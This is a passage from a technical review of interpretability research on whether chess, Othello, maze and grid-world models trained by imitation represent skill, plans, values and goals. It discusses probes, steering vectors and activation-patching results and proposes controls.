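where z is the activation vector and b_c is a constant for each move. The researchers kept only positions in which the best move addresses the concept, for example by capturing the weakly defended piece on e5. The layer for that concept could therefore learn to favour every move that ends on e5, using b_c alone and no information from the activations. Such a layer would do well on its own positions at any rating and badly on other concepts' positions, which is the pattern they found. Retraining b_c while leaving W_c at its original values would show how much of the improvement comes from this.

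Feature steering is less open to that objection because it works inside the network. The rise to 42.7%, against 16.3% for random features, is good evidence that the concepts can affect the move more than they normally do at a low rating. Average probe accuracy on the steered activations changed by less than one point, so the steering didn't work by making the concepts much easier to decode. The researchers did help the steering, though, by amplifying the concept they already knew to be relevant in each position and tuning the strength for each concept and rating.

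Jiao and colleagues say that their result supports the second hypothesis but does not show that it is the only mechanism. They add that success at the output layer does not mean Maia-2 normally adjusts for skill there, since that layer is the same for all ratings and the rating acts earlier. Their concepts do not cover planning several moves ahead or long-term judgement. They do not claim that language models imitate novices in the same way, or that a weak answer from a language model is deliberate concealment.

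### Style as a vector

Two players with the same rating can play very differently. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) learned a separate vector of 256 numbers for each of 47,864 Lichess players. A player's vector determines how to mix a shared set of small adjustments to a chess network's weights so that the network predicts that player's moves. Given 100 games by one of these players, the method correctly identified the player from among all 47,864 in 94.4% of cases.

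Skill and style turn out to share this space. Omi and colleagues took 100 pairs of weak and strong players and moved gradually from one vector to the other:

(1 − λ)·weak + λ·strong

As the weight λ on the strong player's vector rose from 0 to 1, the mixed player's win rate against the strong player increased roughly linearly to about half. Subtracting the average vector of all players from the average vector of players who make unusual use of a pair of bishops gave a vector for that style. Adding it to 2,000 other players' vectors shifted their predicted moves toward the style, with modest effects on other traits.

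Unlike Karvonen, Omi and colleagues fitted a separate vector to each identified player. Their result therefore shows that a network can use a compact description of a person, but not that a network trained on anonymous games would form one. Their chess network is also convolutional, not a transformer. The bishop trait is also hard to place in the noisily rational model. A player may keep both bishops because they believe it helps them win, or just because they enjoy playing with them, which would be a small goal of its own. Ordinary games can't easily separate these two explanations.

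### An Othello player with a favourite corner

Building a trait into the data avoids this ambiguity. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin generated 5 million Othello games by artificial players that each favour one corner of the board. On 80% of turns, a player makes the legal move that ranks highest on a list of squares starting from its corner. On the other turns, it chooses a legal move at random. This "player type" is closer to a goal than to skill, because players of different types prefer different moves in the same position.

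Linear probes on a transformer trained on these games identified the favourite corner with up to 99% accuracy. Baldwin recognised that discs pile up near that corner, so a probe could succeed by reading the board. To measure this effect, Baldwin also probed for player type in a network trained on purely random games, whose training gave it no reason to represent preferences, and those probes reached 93% accuracy.

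The remaining gap suggests that the first network represents the type itself, but a baseline based on moves would be a stricter test. With ten legal moves, a player makes their favourite with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.02. A move is therefore 41 times as likely from the type that ranks it first as from a type that prefers a different move. Simply counting how often the player chose each type's favourite move might well reach 99% too.

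Steering only partly worked. In one game by a top-left player, Baldwin added the direction for "top right", and the network's most probable move became the one nearest the top right corner. But the previously most probable move was still more probable than the remaining legal moves. No setting fully reversed a preference from top left to bottom right, and stronger vectors made all moves, legal or not, about equally probable. Changing a single layer had no lasting effect, so Baldwin repeated the edit at several layers.

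The board probes show one likely cause. The represented board became badly distorted as soon as Baldwin added the player-type vector, and later layers gradually restored it. Player type and disc position are correlated in the training games, so the probe's direction probably contains some of both. Comparing players of different types on the same board might give a direction that better isolates player type, much like balancing the corridor walkers within each cell.

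### From skill to goal

Karvonen's second blog post describes the network with the skill vector as performing better when it is "trying" to win instead of emulating a weak player. The scare quotes are appropriate because weak players are trying to win too. In the noisily rational model, they have the same goal g as strong players but a lower β, so raising β can turn a weak player into a strong one without changing the goal.

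There is still a serious argument that a skill vector implies something about goals. Suppose that adding it really does raise β. From the formula for the noisily rational demonstrator, a small increase in β changes the log-probability of each move at the rate

d ln P(a | s, g) / dβ = Q_g(s, a) − (average Q_g over the moves, weighted by probability)

Moves become more likely if they score above average and less likely if they score below it. To apply this change correctly in new positions, a network needs some quantity that ranks moves as the score Q_g does. A move can only be better relative to some goal, so such a network would contain at least an implicit standard of good chess. The skill vector works after random openings, which lends this some support because Karvonen's network can't have memorised good replies to those positions.

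The reply is that a table of what strong players do would be enough. Imagine that the network stores two sets of habits, one from strong players and one from weak players, and predicts

P(a | s) = w·P_strong(a | s) + (1 − w)·P_weak(a | s)

The skill vector then only has to raise w. The table could consist of general patterns, such as "strong players move a piece that is under attack", rather than whole positions, and these patterns would carry over to unusual openings. The table wouldn't have to represent winning or how good a move is. It would also account for the smooth change between weak and strong players that Omi and colleagues found, and for much of Maia-2's response to ratings.

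In principle, the two accounts lead to different predictions. If 60% of strong players and 20% of weak ones find a move, blending their habits cannot give it a probability above 60%, but raising β can if the move has the highest score. One could therefore test whether steering can make a network play better than anyone in its training data.

Even that would not settle the question, because a model can outplay its demonstrators without any change to its activations. *Transcendence* (2024) trained transformers on Lichess games by players below a maximum rating and studied when such a model can outperform those players. According to its theory, the model cannot do so if it samples moves at their predicted probabilities, but it can if it learns from several experts and samples at a low temperature. Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and rescales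 the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% become about 81%, 14% and 5%. The model therefore becomes less likely to copy errors that differ from player to player and more likely to choose the move most players agree on.

For noisily rational demonstrators with equal skill, sampling at temperature T is the same as replacing their rationality parameter β with β/T. Lowering the temperature, which is a fixed calculation on the output, can therefore raise skill without evaluating the moves, as long as the most common move is usually a good one. A skill vector could raise skill in a similar way, by concentrating the network's predictions on the most likely moves. Ruling out this explanation of Karvonen's results would require a comparison with low-temperature sampling.

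Training data with more than one goal would allow a more direct test. Researchers could mix ordinary games with games by players of various skill levels who are trying to lose, and build a skill vector only from the players who are trying to win. They would then add this vector while the network predicts the moves of a player who is trying to lose. If the vector raises β and leaves the goal unchanged, the network should predict moves that lose more efficiently, such as giving pieces away sooner. If the vector represents the habits of strong players who are trying to win, the network should start to predict good moves instead.

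## Future moves and the value of a position

A chess player's plan and the value of a position both depend on what the player wants, while the placement of the pieces doesn't. A network that represents a plan or a value is therefore closer to representing a goal than one that represents only the board. The best evidence that a network represents plans comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose neural network learned from the engine's own search instead of from people's games.

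### A network that imitates a search

Leela combines a transformer with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The transformer has two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which tells the search where to look first, and the value head predicts the result of the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the training. The engine plays against itself, and the policy head learns to match the share of the search's visits that each move received:

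L = −Σₐ (N(a)/N) ln p(a | s)

N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and N is the total. If the search gives one move 600 of its 800 visits, the target for that move is 0.75. The value head learns from the final results of the same games.

The policy head therefore imitates a planner. It is trained to match a distribution over moves that summarises a search through later positions, whereas a human game record contains only the move played. Game results also influence this training, because the search favours moves that the value head rates highly, and the value head learned from who won. Both heads read the same residual stream, so training pushes information about the likely result into it. Leela also receives the current board as input, so it does not have to work out the position from a list of moves.

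### Looking two moves ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the policy network looks ahead to future moves without the search. On its own, the network plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The version they studied learned from searches by an earlier Leela model. It has 15 layers and keeps one residual-stream vector for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final vectors at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves in the vectors at those moves' squares.

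The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed, since there would be no reason to expect it to represent a solution it had missed. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Sacrifices like this are overrepresented. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% before filtering. The results are weaker in the other 17%.

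Activation patching required a second version of each puzzle's board with one small change, such as an added or missing piece. The researchers picked changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activation at one square and layer from the altered board into a run on the original. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also had large effects, as expected. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

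One attention head in layer 12 carries information from the square where the third move lands back to the square where the first move lands. In 29.8% of puzzles, the link between these two squares is the strongest of the head's 4,096 links. Setting this link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

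Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. If the third move is a rook move, for instance, blocking the information that "rook heads" take from the square where the rook lands should hide what it would attack from there. In 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, blocking the heads that match the moving piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

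The probe has the same form as an attention link. It compares the vector at every square y with the vector at the first move's landing square:

p(third move lands on y) = softmax(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_first + c)

U and V are learned matrices. The probe predicted the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network. That baseline is weak, because a person who sees the board and the first move of a forced win can often name the third, and a good classifier might do the same. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the probe, since they show that the network uses information stored on the square of a future move when it picks the current one.

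### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test whether Leela compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probe accuracy falls with distance and is low for the seventh move, though still higher than for an untrained network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the correct move in most types of five-move puzzle.

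The results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz sees signs of a shared mechanism for the third, fifth and seventh moves, but the variation across puzzle types would also fit a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect.

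On a separate set of 609 puzzles, Cruz disturbed the squares that belonged to one line of play, and the network often switched to another line. This suggests that the network represents more than one line at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the layers of a newer Leela network into sparse features and similarly found largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves.

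In one position studied by Lin and colleagues, White can mate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture with check 35.8%. They trace this preference to too much weight on a defensive consideration involving White's g2 pawn. If the network simply compared lines by whether they win, it should clearly prefer the mate in one.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

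Sandmann and colleagues show that such cases are common. They applied the policy head to the residual stream after each layer to see which move the network would output if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move is the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output. Of these, 45.6% end in checkmate.

The network still seems to look ahead in these positions. A probe for the third move is up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves, and cutting the same link in layer 12 still makes the winning move less likely. But the late layers favour safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network at layer 13, just before the last layer, to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved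 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Some of this gain may come from a general bias toward attacking moves, which suits puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover suppressed answers. Random vectors helped much less. The last layer also improves play overall, since the network's rating in a tournament between layers rises from 1670 without it to 2268 with it.

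The demonstrator would not have made these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. Leela's value head also rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the chosen move in 97.0% of cases. For that comparison, the network had to be run separately on each new board, so it may not have had both values available when it chose. Still, the line it represents, the values it assigns and the move it plays can disagree, which is some evidence against the idea that one represented goal governs all three. Jiao and colleagues found a similar gap in Maia-2, where facts about the board stay decodable even when the model blunders.

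### An image model trained to draw one move

Leela learned from a search and from game results, so look-ahead in Leela is weak evidence about models trained only on moves. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, where they fine-tuned a pretrained image generator on pictures of Lichess puzzles. The model redraws the board with the moving piece's starting square in blue and its destination in red. Its training data include only the first move of each solution, with no later moves or game results.

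Razlighi and colleagues then trained linear probes to rank the squares by how likely they were to belong to the opponent's reply or to the player's move after that. They left out squares that earlier moves had used, because a probe could otherwise succeed by finding the coloured marks. The table gives the average precision on 3,679 test puzzles. A score of 100 would mean the correct squares always ranked first.

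| Information given to the probe | Opponent's reply | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| Board and true first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The baseline that includes the true first move is much stricter than an untrained network, and the trained model still beats it by about six or seven points. However, that baseline is a weighted sum over the pieces on and around each square, so it can't easily represent features such as whether a piece is defended. The image model probably computes such features to choose its own move, and they would make the reply easier to predict even if the model never computed one. The researchers did not intervene on the information the probes found, so its role in choosing the move is unknown.

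Razlighi and colleagues also trained a video model to draw whole solution lines, including the opponent's replies. The model draws the opponent's best reply in 51.4% of puzzles after a correct first move, but in only 28.6% after a wrong one. After a wrong move, the reply it draws leaves the moving side's winning chances 35.9 points higher than the best reply would. They call this wishful thinking. Every line in the training data begins with a winning move and continues accordingly, so a simpler explanation is that the model predicts how puzzles usually go, whether or not the first move works.

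### Win probability as a training target

Value may seem a better route to the goal than future moves, because a network that estimates who is winning must have some notion of winning. In many chess models, though, training asks for this estimate directly. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million human games. At each move i, its loss adds three terms:

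−ln p(moveᵢ) + (t − tᵢ)² + (v − result)²

Here t is the predicted thinking time, tᵢ is the actual thinking time, and v is the predicted result, with 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the actual values. If White wins 60% of games from similar positions, draws 20% and loses 20%, the best v is 0.4.

Allie computes v from its last layer with a single weighted sum and a squashing function, so a linear probe for win probability at that layer would only recover information the value output already uses. The same applies to two features that Lin and colleagues found in Leela's last layer, one active on squares across the board when the predicted value is above 0.8 and the other when it is below −0.8. Maia-2 also learned to predict game results, so it is unsurprising that engine evaluations can be decoded from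 it.

Forecasting a result is also different from preferring it. A spectator can judge that White is winning without caring who wins, and a player trying to lose would need the same judgement. The value is evidence of a goal only if it influences which move the network chooses. One version of Allie does use the value to choose moves, but through a separate search that Zhang and colleagues added.

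### Value in models trained on moves alone

Estimating who is winning can help a network predict the next move. Allie's vocabulary, for example, includes resignation as a move, and people resign when they are losing. More generally, if demonstrators are noisily rational, the score of each action determines how likely they are to take it.

But a model can also predict moves well without representing value. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, shows that for several natural classes of problem an expert's value function is much easier to represent than its policy. One reason is that a policy includes arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Suppose a walker has two equally short routes to an exit and always takes the shaded one. Both routes have the same value, but a next-step predictor still has to learn which one the walker takes.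 Its loss rewards matching the policy and doesn't require it to represent the simpler value function.

There is little evidence from such models. Karvonen trained probes for the board and the players' ratings, but not for who was winning. The nearest equivalent in a game is *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), which trained a GPT-2-style transformer on more than two million simulated poker hands. The demonstrators were simulated players who acted on estimates of their equity, meaning their chance of winning the hand, combined with a random playing style. However, the model was trained to fill in hidden tokens in each record, which is not pure next-move prediction.

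A non-linear probe's estimates of equity correlated at 0.59 with the true values, which accounts for about 35% of the variance. The category of a player's hand, such as a pair, was easier to decode, with about 98% accuracy for a non-linear probe and 80% for a linear one. Probes decoded equity best from the first few layers and less well from later ones. Kamel and colleagues suggest that deeper layers keep only what helps to predict the next token. If so, the model may no longer represent equity by the time it selects an action.

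The non-linear probe may instead have calculated hand strength itself, since the early layers are close to the input and a player's cards largely determine equity. The paper's main text reports no comparison with an untrained network and no intervention that would rule this out.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses a better design, in robotics. It probes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, to predict whether an attempt will succeed. These models were trained only to imitate actions, with no signal for reward or success. The controls compare attempts at the same task and the same timestep, so the probe can't score well just by detecting an easy task or an attempt that is nearly over. The study then uses the probe's score to choose among actions the model proposes. A higher success rate would show that the information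 is good enough to guide a choice, though the model might not use it when acting alone. A chess version could compare positions with the same material at the same move number, taken from games with different results.

### The placebo in the pin study

Even if an intervention changes a network's value estimate, it may reveal little about how the network chooses moves. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines absolute pins in a chess transformer that learned its value estimates from an engine. In an absolute pin, a piece may not leave a line because it shields its own king. A linear probe for these pins beat three baselines: a probe on a plain encoding of the board, one on an untrained network and one with random labels.

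Pushing activations along the pin direction changed the predicted value. But an equal push along the placebo, the direction for a king merely in line with a rook, bishop or queen, changed it more, so the result is not good evidence that the network uses pins as such. A random direction would have been a much weaker control, because most random directions correspond to nothing the network computes.

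The study also scored each available move after the push. The recommended move rarely changed, even though the value often crossed into a different range. The push could have raised or lowered the value of every move together, leaving their order the same. An intervention on a goal should change how the moves rank. In both this 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter one, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where the push had the most effect.

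### From a plan to a goal

The Leela results support a serious argument that representing a plan implies representing a goal, much as planning a route to the station implies having the station as a destination. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a position has some 27,000 possible three-move lines, and Leela's activations encode one that wins for the player to move. That can't be luck, so some part of the computation must separate winning lines from losing ones, and a line can only be winning relative to a goal. The line also includes a good reply by the opponent, judged by the opposite standard.

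But the standard can be built into the weights. If a programmer writes code that always sorts numbers from low to high, no variable stores that order while the program runs, and reversing it requires rewriting the code. A program that takes the order as a setting does have such a variable. Leela may resemble the program with the built-in order. Its weights could detect an attacked king with no escape and strengthen the move that leads there, without any activation that encodes winning as the aim. Since winning is the aim in every training game, the network doesn't need to store it separately.

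Imitation weakens the inference further because the search that produced Leela's training targets had already compared the lines, so the network only had to learn which moves the search tends to select. The network can represent a future move because that move helps predict the demonstrator's choice.

The reply is the stronger argument about representation. Even on this reply, Leela's computation is organised around winning, which some people would call having a goal. But a probe can read a goal, and a steering vector can change it, only if the activations encode it, and a built-in standard isn't encoded there, however good the plans it produces.

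Varying the goal would separate the two possibilities. Researchers could train a single network on two searches, one set up to win and the other to lose. They would then change the represented goal in an early layer and decode the third move. If the network plans from its goal, the decoded third move should change along with the chosen move. If only the chosen move changed, the goal would be affecting the output separately from the plan, much as the late preference for safe play does in Leela.

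Some versions of the image model come close to this. Razlighi and colleagues trained them with several prompts. Half asked for the best move, and the rest asked for any legal move or a plausible losing one. Steering the output away from what the model would draw for a losing move raised its accuracy on test puzzles from 31.8% to 40.9%, so it evidently distinguishes the requests. The probes for later moves used only the winning lines as labels, so they don't show whether a request for a losing move makes the model represent a different continuation.

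## Goals given in the prompt: mazes and grid worlds

In some tasks, the prompt includes the goal. A maze prompt, for example, specifies the cell where the path must end, so two examples can share a maze but have different targets. A probe may find only a copy of the prompt, so we need to know whether the target affects the whole route or the network just copies it to the end of the path.

### Mazes written as text

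In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes in which every cell has its own token. Each example lists the pairs of neighbouring cells that are connected, in random order, then gives the origin, the target and the shortest path between them. Special markers separate these parts. For example, a tiny maze might have the connections (0,1)–(1,1), (0,0)–(0,1) and (0,1)–(0,2). If the origin is (0,0) and the target is (1,1), the path is (0,0), (0,1), (1,1). If the target were (0,2), only the last step of the path would differ.

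Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied two models in detail. They trained the smaller one, called "hallway", only on mazes without forks, and the larger one, "jirpy", on mazes with forks. In jirpy, linear probes recovered the maze from the activations at a single token, the marker for the start of the path. Each side of each cell had its own probe, and at the second layer the probes identified more than 90% of walls and openings correctly. In a 6×6 maze without loops, a probe that ignored the activations could get about 65% by marking the outer border as wall and everything else as open. In hallway, the probes found no clear linear representation of the maze.

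Ivanitskiy and colleagues examined attention heads mainly in the hallway model. One head in a late layer attends to the cells connected to the current one, which would help the model avoid crossing walls. Another, in an early layer, consistently attends to the marker that ends the target field. They suggest that a later head then reads the target, which is the token just before that marker, and that the model uses it to choose a branch at forks and to recognise the end of the path. They did not switch off either head to test this.

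### Reaching the target through walls

The researchers tested the models' behavior by having them generate complete paths. The table gives percentages for some of the test sets, each with 256 mazes.

| Model and test mazes | First step correct | Path respects the walls | Path ends at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 6×6, no forks | 71.5 | 54.3 | 87.1 |
| Hallway, 6×6, forks | 67.2 | 37.5 | 94.5 |
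| Jirpy, 6×6, forks | 86.7 | 84.0 | 99.2 |
| Jirpy, 7×7, forks | 60.2 | 29.7 | 98.4 |
| Hallway, 7×7, forks and some loops | 66.8 | 74.2 | 28.9 |

On 6×6 mazes with forks, which were not in its training data, hallway reached the target in 94.5% of mazes but avoided crossing walls in only 37.5%. It therefore went through a wall to reach the target in at least 57% of them. Jirpy also reached the target by going through walls on 7×7 grids, which were larger than the mazes it had learned to solve.

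The target evidently affects the end of the path much more than the route. A simple copying rule could produce this. The model would output one connected cell after another and, when it can't continue, output the target and the end-of-path marker. Copying the target at that point is always correct in training because every training path ends there. After a wrong turn, the same rule would make the path jump from a dead end to the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that outputs often consist of an invalid path, then the target, then the end marker, and that some paths reach the target from a dead end.

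The copying rule doesn't obviously explain why hallway did so much worse on 7×7 mazes than on 6×6 ones. On 6×6 mazes with some loops, it reached the target in 92.6% of cases. On 7×7 mazes of the same kind, it respected the walls in 74.2% of cases but reached the target in only 28.9%.

A pull towards the target at every step could also make paths cross walls. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave mazes in a similar format to four commercial chat models. The models' most common failure was to follow the straight-line distance to the target and ignore the walls. The origin and target were always at opposite corners, so the study can't show whether the paths would have followed a target placed elsewhere. Copying should produce one jump at the end, possibly across half the maze, whereas a pull towards the target should produce short steps through walls along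 the way.

Using the target for more than copying lowers the training loss only slightly. During training, the network sees the demonstrator's true steps so far, so after a fork it can continue down the same corridor without using the target. On a ten-step path with a single two-way fork, ignoring the target adds ln 2 to the loss at that fork, an average of about 0.07 per step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) tested this on path-finding tasks in which only the first step requires a choice. The models learned to follow whichever branch they were on, even if it did not lead to the goal, but failed to learn the first step. Models trained without seeing the true earlier steps learned the first step too.

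### Editing the maze but not the target

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether such models use their representation of the maze. Their two models, Stan and Terry, solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Each connection in the prompt is followed by a semicolon, where attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two connected cells. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations just after this layer, then fitted decision trees to find the features that indicate each connection. Terry has one feature per connection. Stan combines a feature specific to each connection with one shared by all connections, which may be why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single probe direction failed.

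Spies and colleagues added a connection by raising its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had seen in a small sample. They removed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model then behaved as if it were in the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence.

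Stan's results are weak evidence that adding connections works better than removing them. Additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the removal tests needed prompts with an extra connection. Those prompts were longer than any Stan could handle after training, so it failed on them even without edits. For Terry, the prompt format may partly explain the difference. When researchers delete a connection's feature, the prompt still lists its two cells, and later layers can read them there. Adding a connection doesn't contradict anything listed in the prompt, because the prompt never lists pairs of cells separated by a wall.

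These edits are good evidence that the models use their map. They are also some evidence that the models use the target, since a new connection is a shortcut only for particular destinations. However, a model that preferred newly opened cells would take some of the same shortcuts, so a control should add connections that lead away from the target and check that the model ignores them.

Spies and colleagues edited only connections, not the target. A similar test for the target would use two prompts with the same maze and origin but different targets, and would copy the activations that encode the target from one run into the other. The two targets should lie several cells down different branches. In the tiny maze above, the next step from the fork is the target itself, so a network that only copies the target would also pass. With the targets farther away, a network that uses the target to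 choose its route should turn into the other branch, while one that only copies it should stay on the old branch and write the new target at the end.

### Searching from the target

Simpler graph tasks provide better evidence that a network can use a goal to choose its next step. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, the goal, which is always a leaf (a node with no children), and the root. The network found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

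At the position where the network chooses the next node, a linear probe for the goal had an F1 score of 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. The first layer therefore copies the goal to that position. Each later layer can then look up the parent of the last node found. Suppose the goal is node 9, its parent is node 4, and node 4's parent is node 2, a child of the root. Starting from 9, the network finds 4 and then 2, so it moves from the root to 2.

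To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head contributes only the identity of that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This shows what information the heads carry, but because the swaps were meant to leave the answer unchanged, it doesn't directly show that inserting another goal would redirect the path.

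When the goal is further away, the network also searches upwards from other nodes and joins the resulting paths. As a fallback, it favours children of the current node that are not leaves, which works only because most leaves are dead ends. This rule doesn't depend on which node is the goal, so the network can use the goal to choose some steps but not others.

Not every network learns to search backwards. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) examined two trained models, and one seemed to search backwards from the goal while the other showed no clear direction.

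A network can also use the target at every step without any search. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained models on paths through a single fixed graph, so the connections could be stored in the weights. A version with one attention layer attended mainly to the goal and the current node. The researchers imitated it with a simple rule:

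next node = the x that maximises e_x · (v_goal + v_current)

Here e_x is the token embedding of node x, and the two v vectors are what the attention layer reads from the goal and the current node. On 500 held-out pairs of nodes, this rule was 99.8% accurate and the network 99.6%, and more than 75% of their paths were identical. The goal's part of the score tends to be higher for nodes closer to the goal, so changing the goal changes the ranking of next steps.

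*ALPINE* (2024) derives a similar sum for a simplified transformer, with one term for the current node's neighbours and one for nodes from which the target can be reached. The second term covers only the node-target connections that appeared in training. The model does not combine a path from A to B with a path from B to C to deduce that C is reachable from A, which limits how well it can use a target in new cases.

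Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, studied two-layer transformers that receive a new graph of up to ten nodes in each prompt. Some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. The first layer gives similar activations to edges that are close in the graph. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that the network picks whichever edge at the current node is nearest to any edge at the target. Their implementation of this procedure finds 99.32% of shortest paths, and the network finds 99.42%. This match is weaker evidence for their proposal because they had to increase the number of coordinates for some graphs before the procedure worked. They also didn't intervene on the target heads.

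### A language model in a grid world

The earlier networks each learned a single task from scratch, but Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight, general-purpose language model. The prompt shows a grid of up to 15×15 cells as text, with symbols for the agent, the goal, walls and open cells, and asks for one move towards the goal. The model writes out some reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, so any goal representation in it might come from training on reward rather than imitation.

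The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's behaviour, at least, adjusts when the goal is moved.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to label every cell as agent, goal, wall or open. The probes read the activations at the last few tokens before the model starts reasoning, together with the coordinates of the cell in question. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe labelled 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear one 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the design of the linear probe makes this doubtful. For a cell (x, y), its score for label c is

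w_c·a + u_c·x + v_c·y + b_c

where a is the activation vector and the other letters are learned weights. The term w_c·a is the same for every cell. This probe therefore couldn't reproduce an irregular pattern of walls even if the model stored each wall along its own direction. A separate linear probe for each cell, like those Ivanitskiy and colleagues used, would be a fairer test.

The non-linear probe labelled the true goal cell as the goal 83–99% of the time (its recall). Its precision was low because it also gave that label to neighbouring cells. If it marked a 3×3 block around the goal, for example, recall would be 100% but precision only 11%. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on 15×15 grids. This imprecision need not limit the model, which can still look up the goal's exact position in the prompt.

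Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes make sense given how it represents the grid. They calculated the optimal moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. The figures are percentages.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
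| 9×9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11×11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13×13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15×15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but shifting the agent and the goal by a cell or two will make some mistakes look optimal by chance. A useful comparison would shift them on the true grid by similar random amounts and count how many mistakes become optimal. At every grid size, the decoded map also explains the model's moves slightly less well than the true grid does.

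The decoded map did better than the true grid when the researchers allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but each extra candidate can only add to the moves that count as optimal. For instance, if the goal candidates lie on both sides of the agent, moving left and moving right can both count as optimal.

### Decoding the route and the pull of a useless key

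Other probes were trained to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. This increase is expected because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning and may have written it down. Longer sequences were easier to decode from activations before the reasoning than after it, but even then the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

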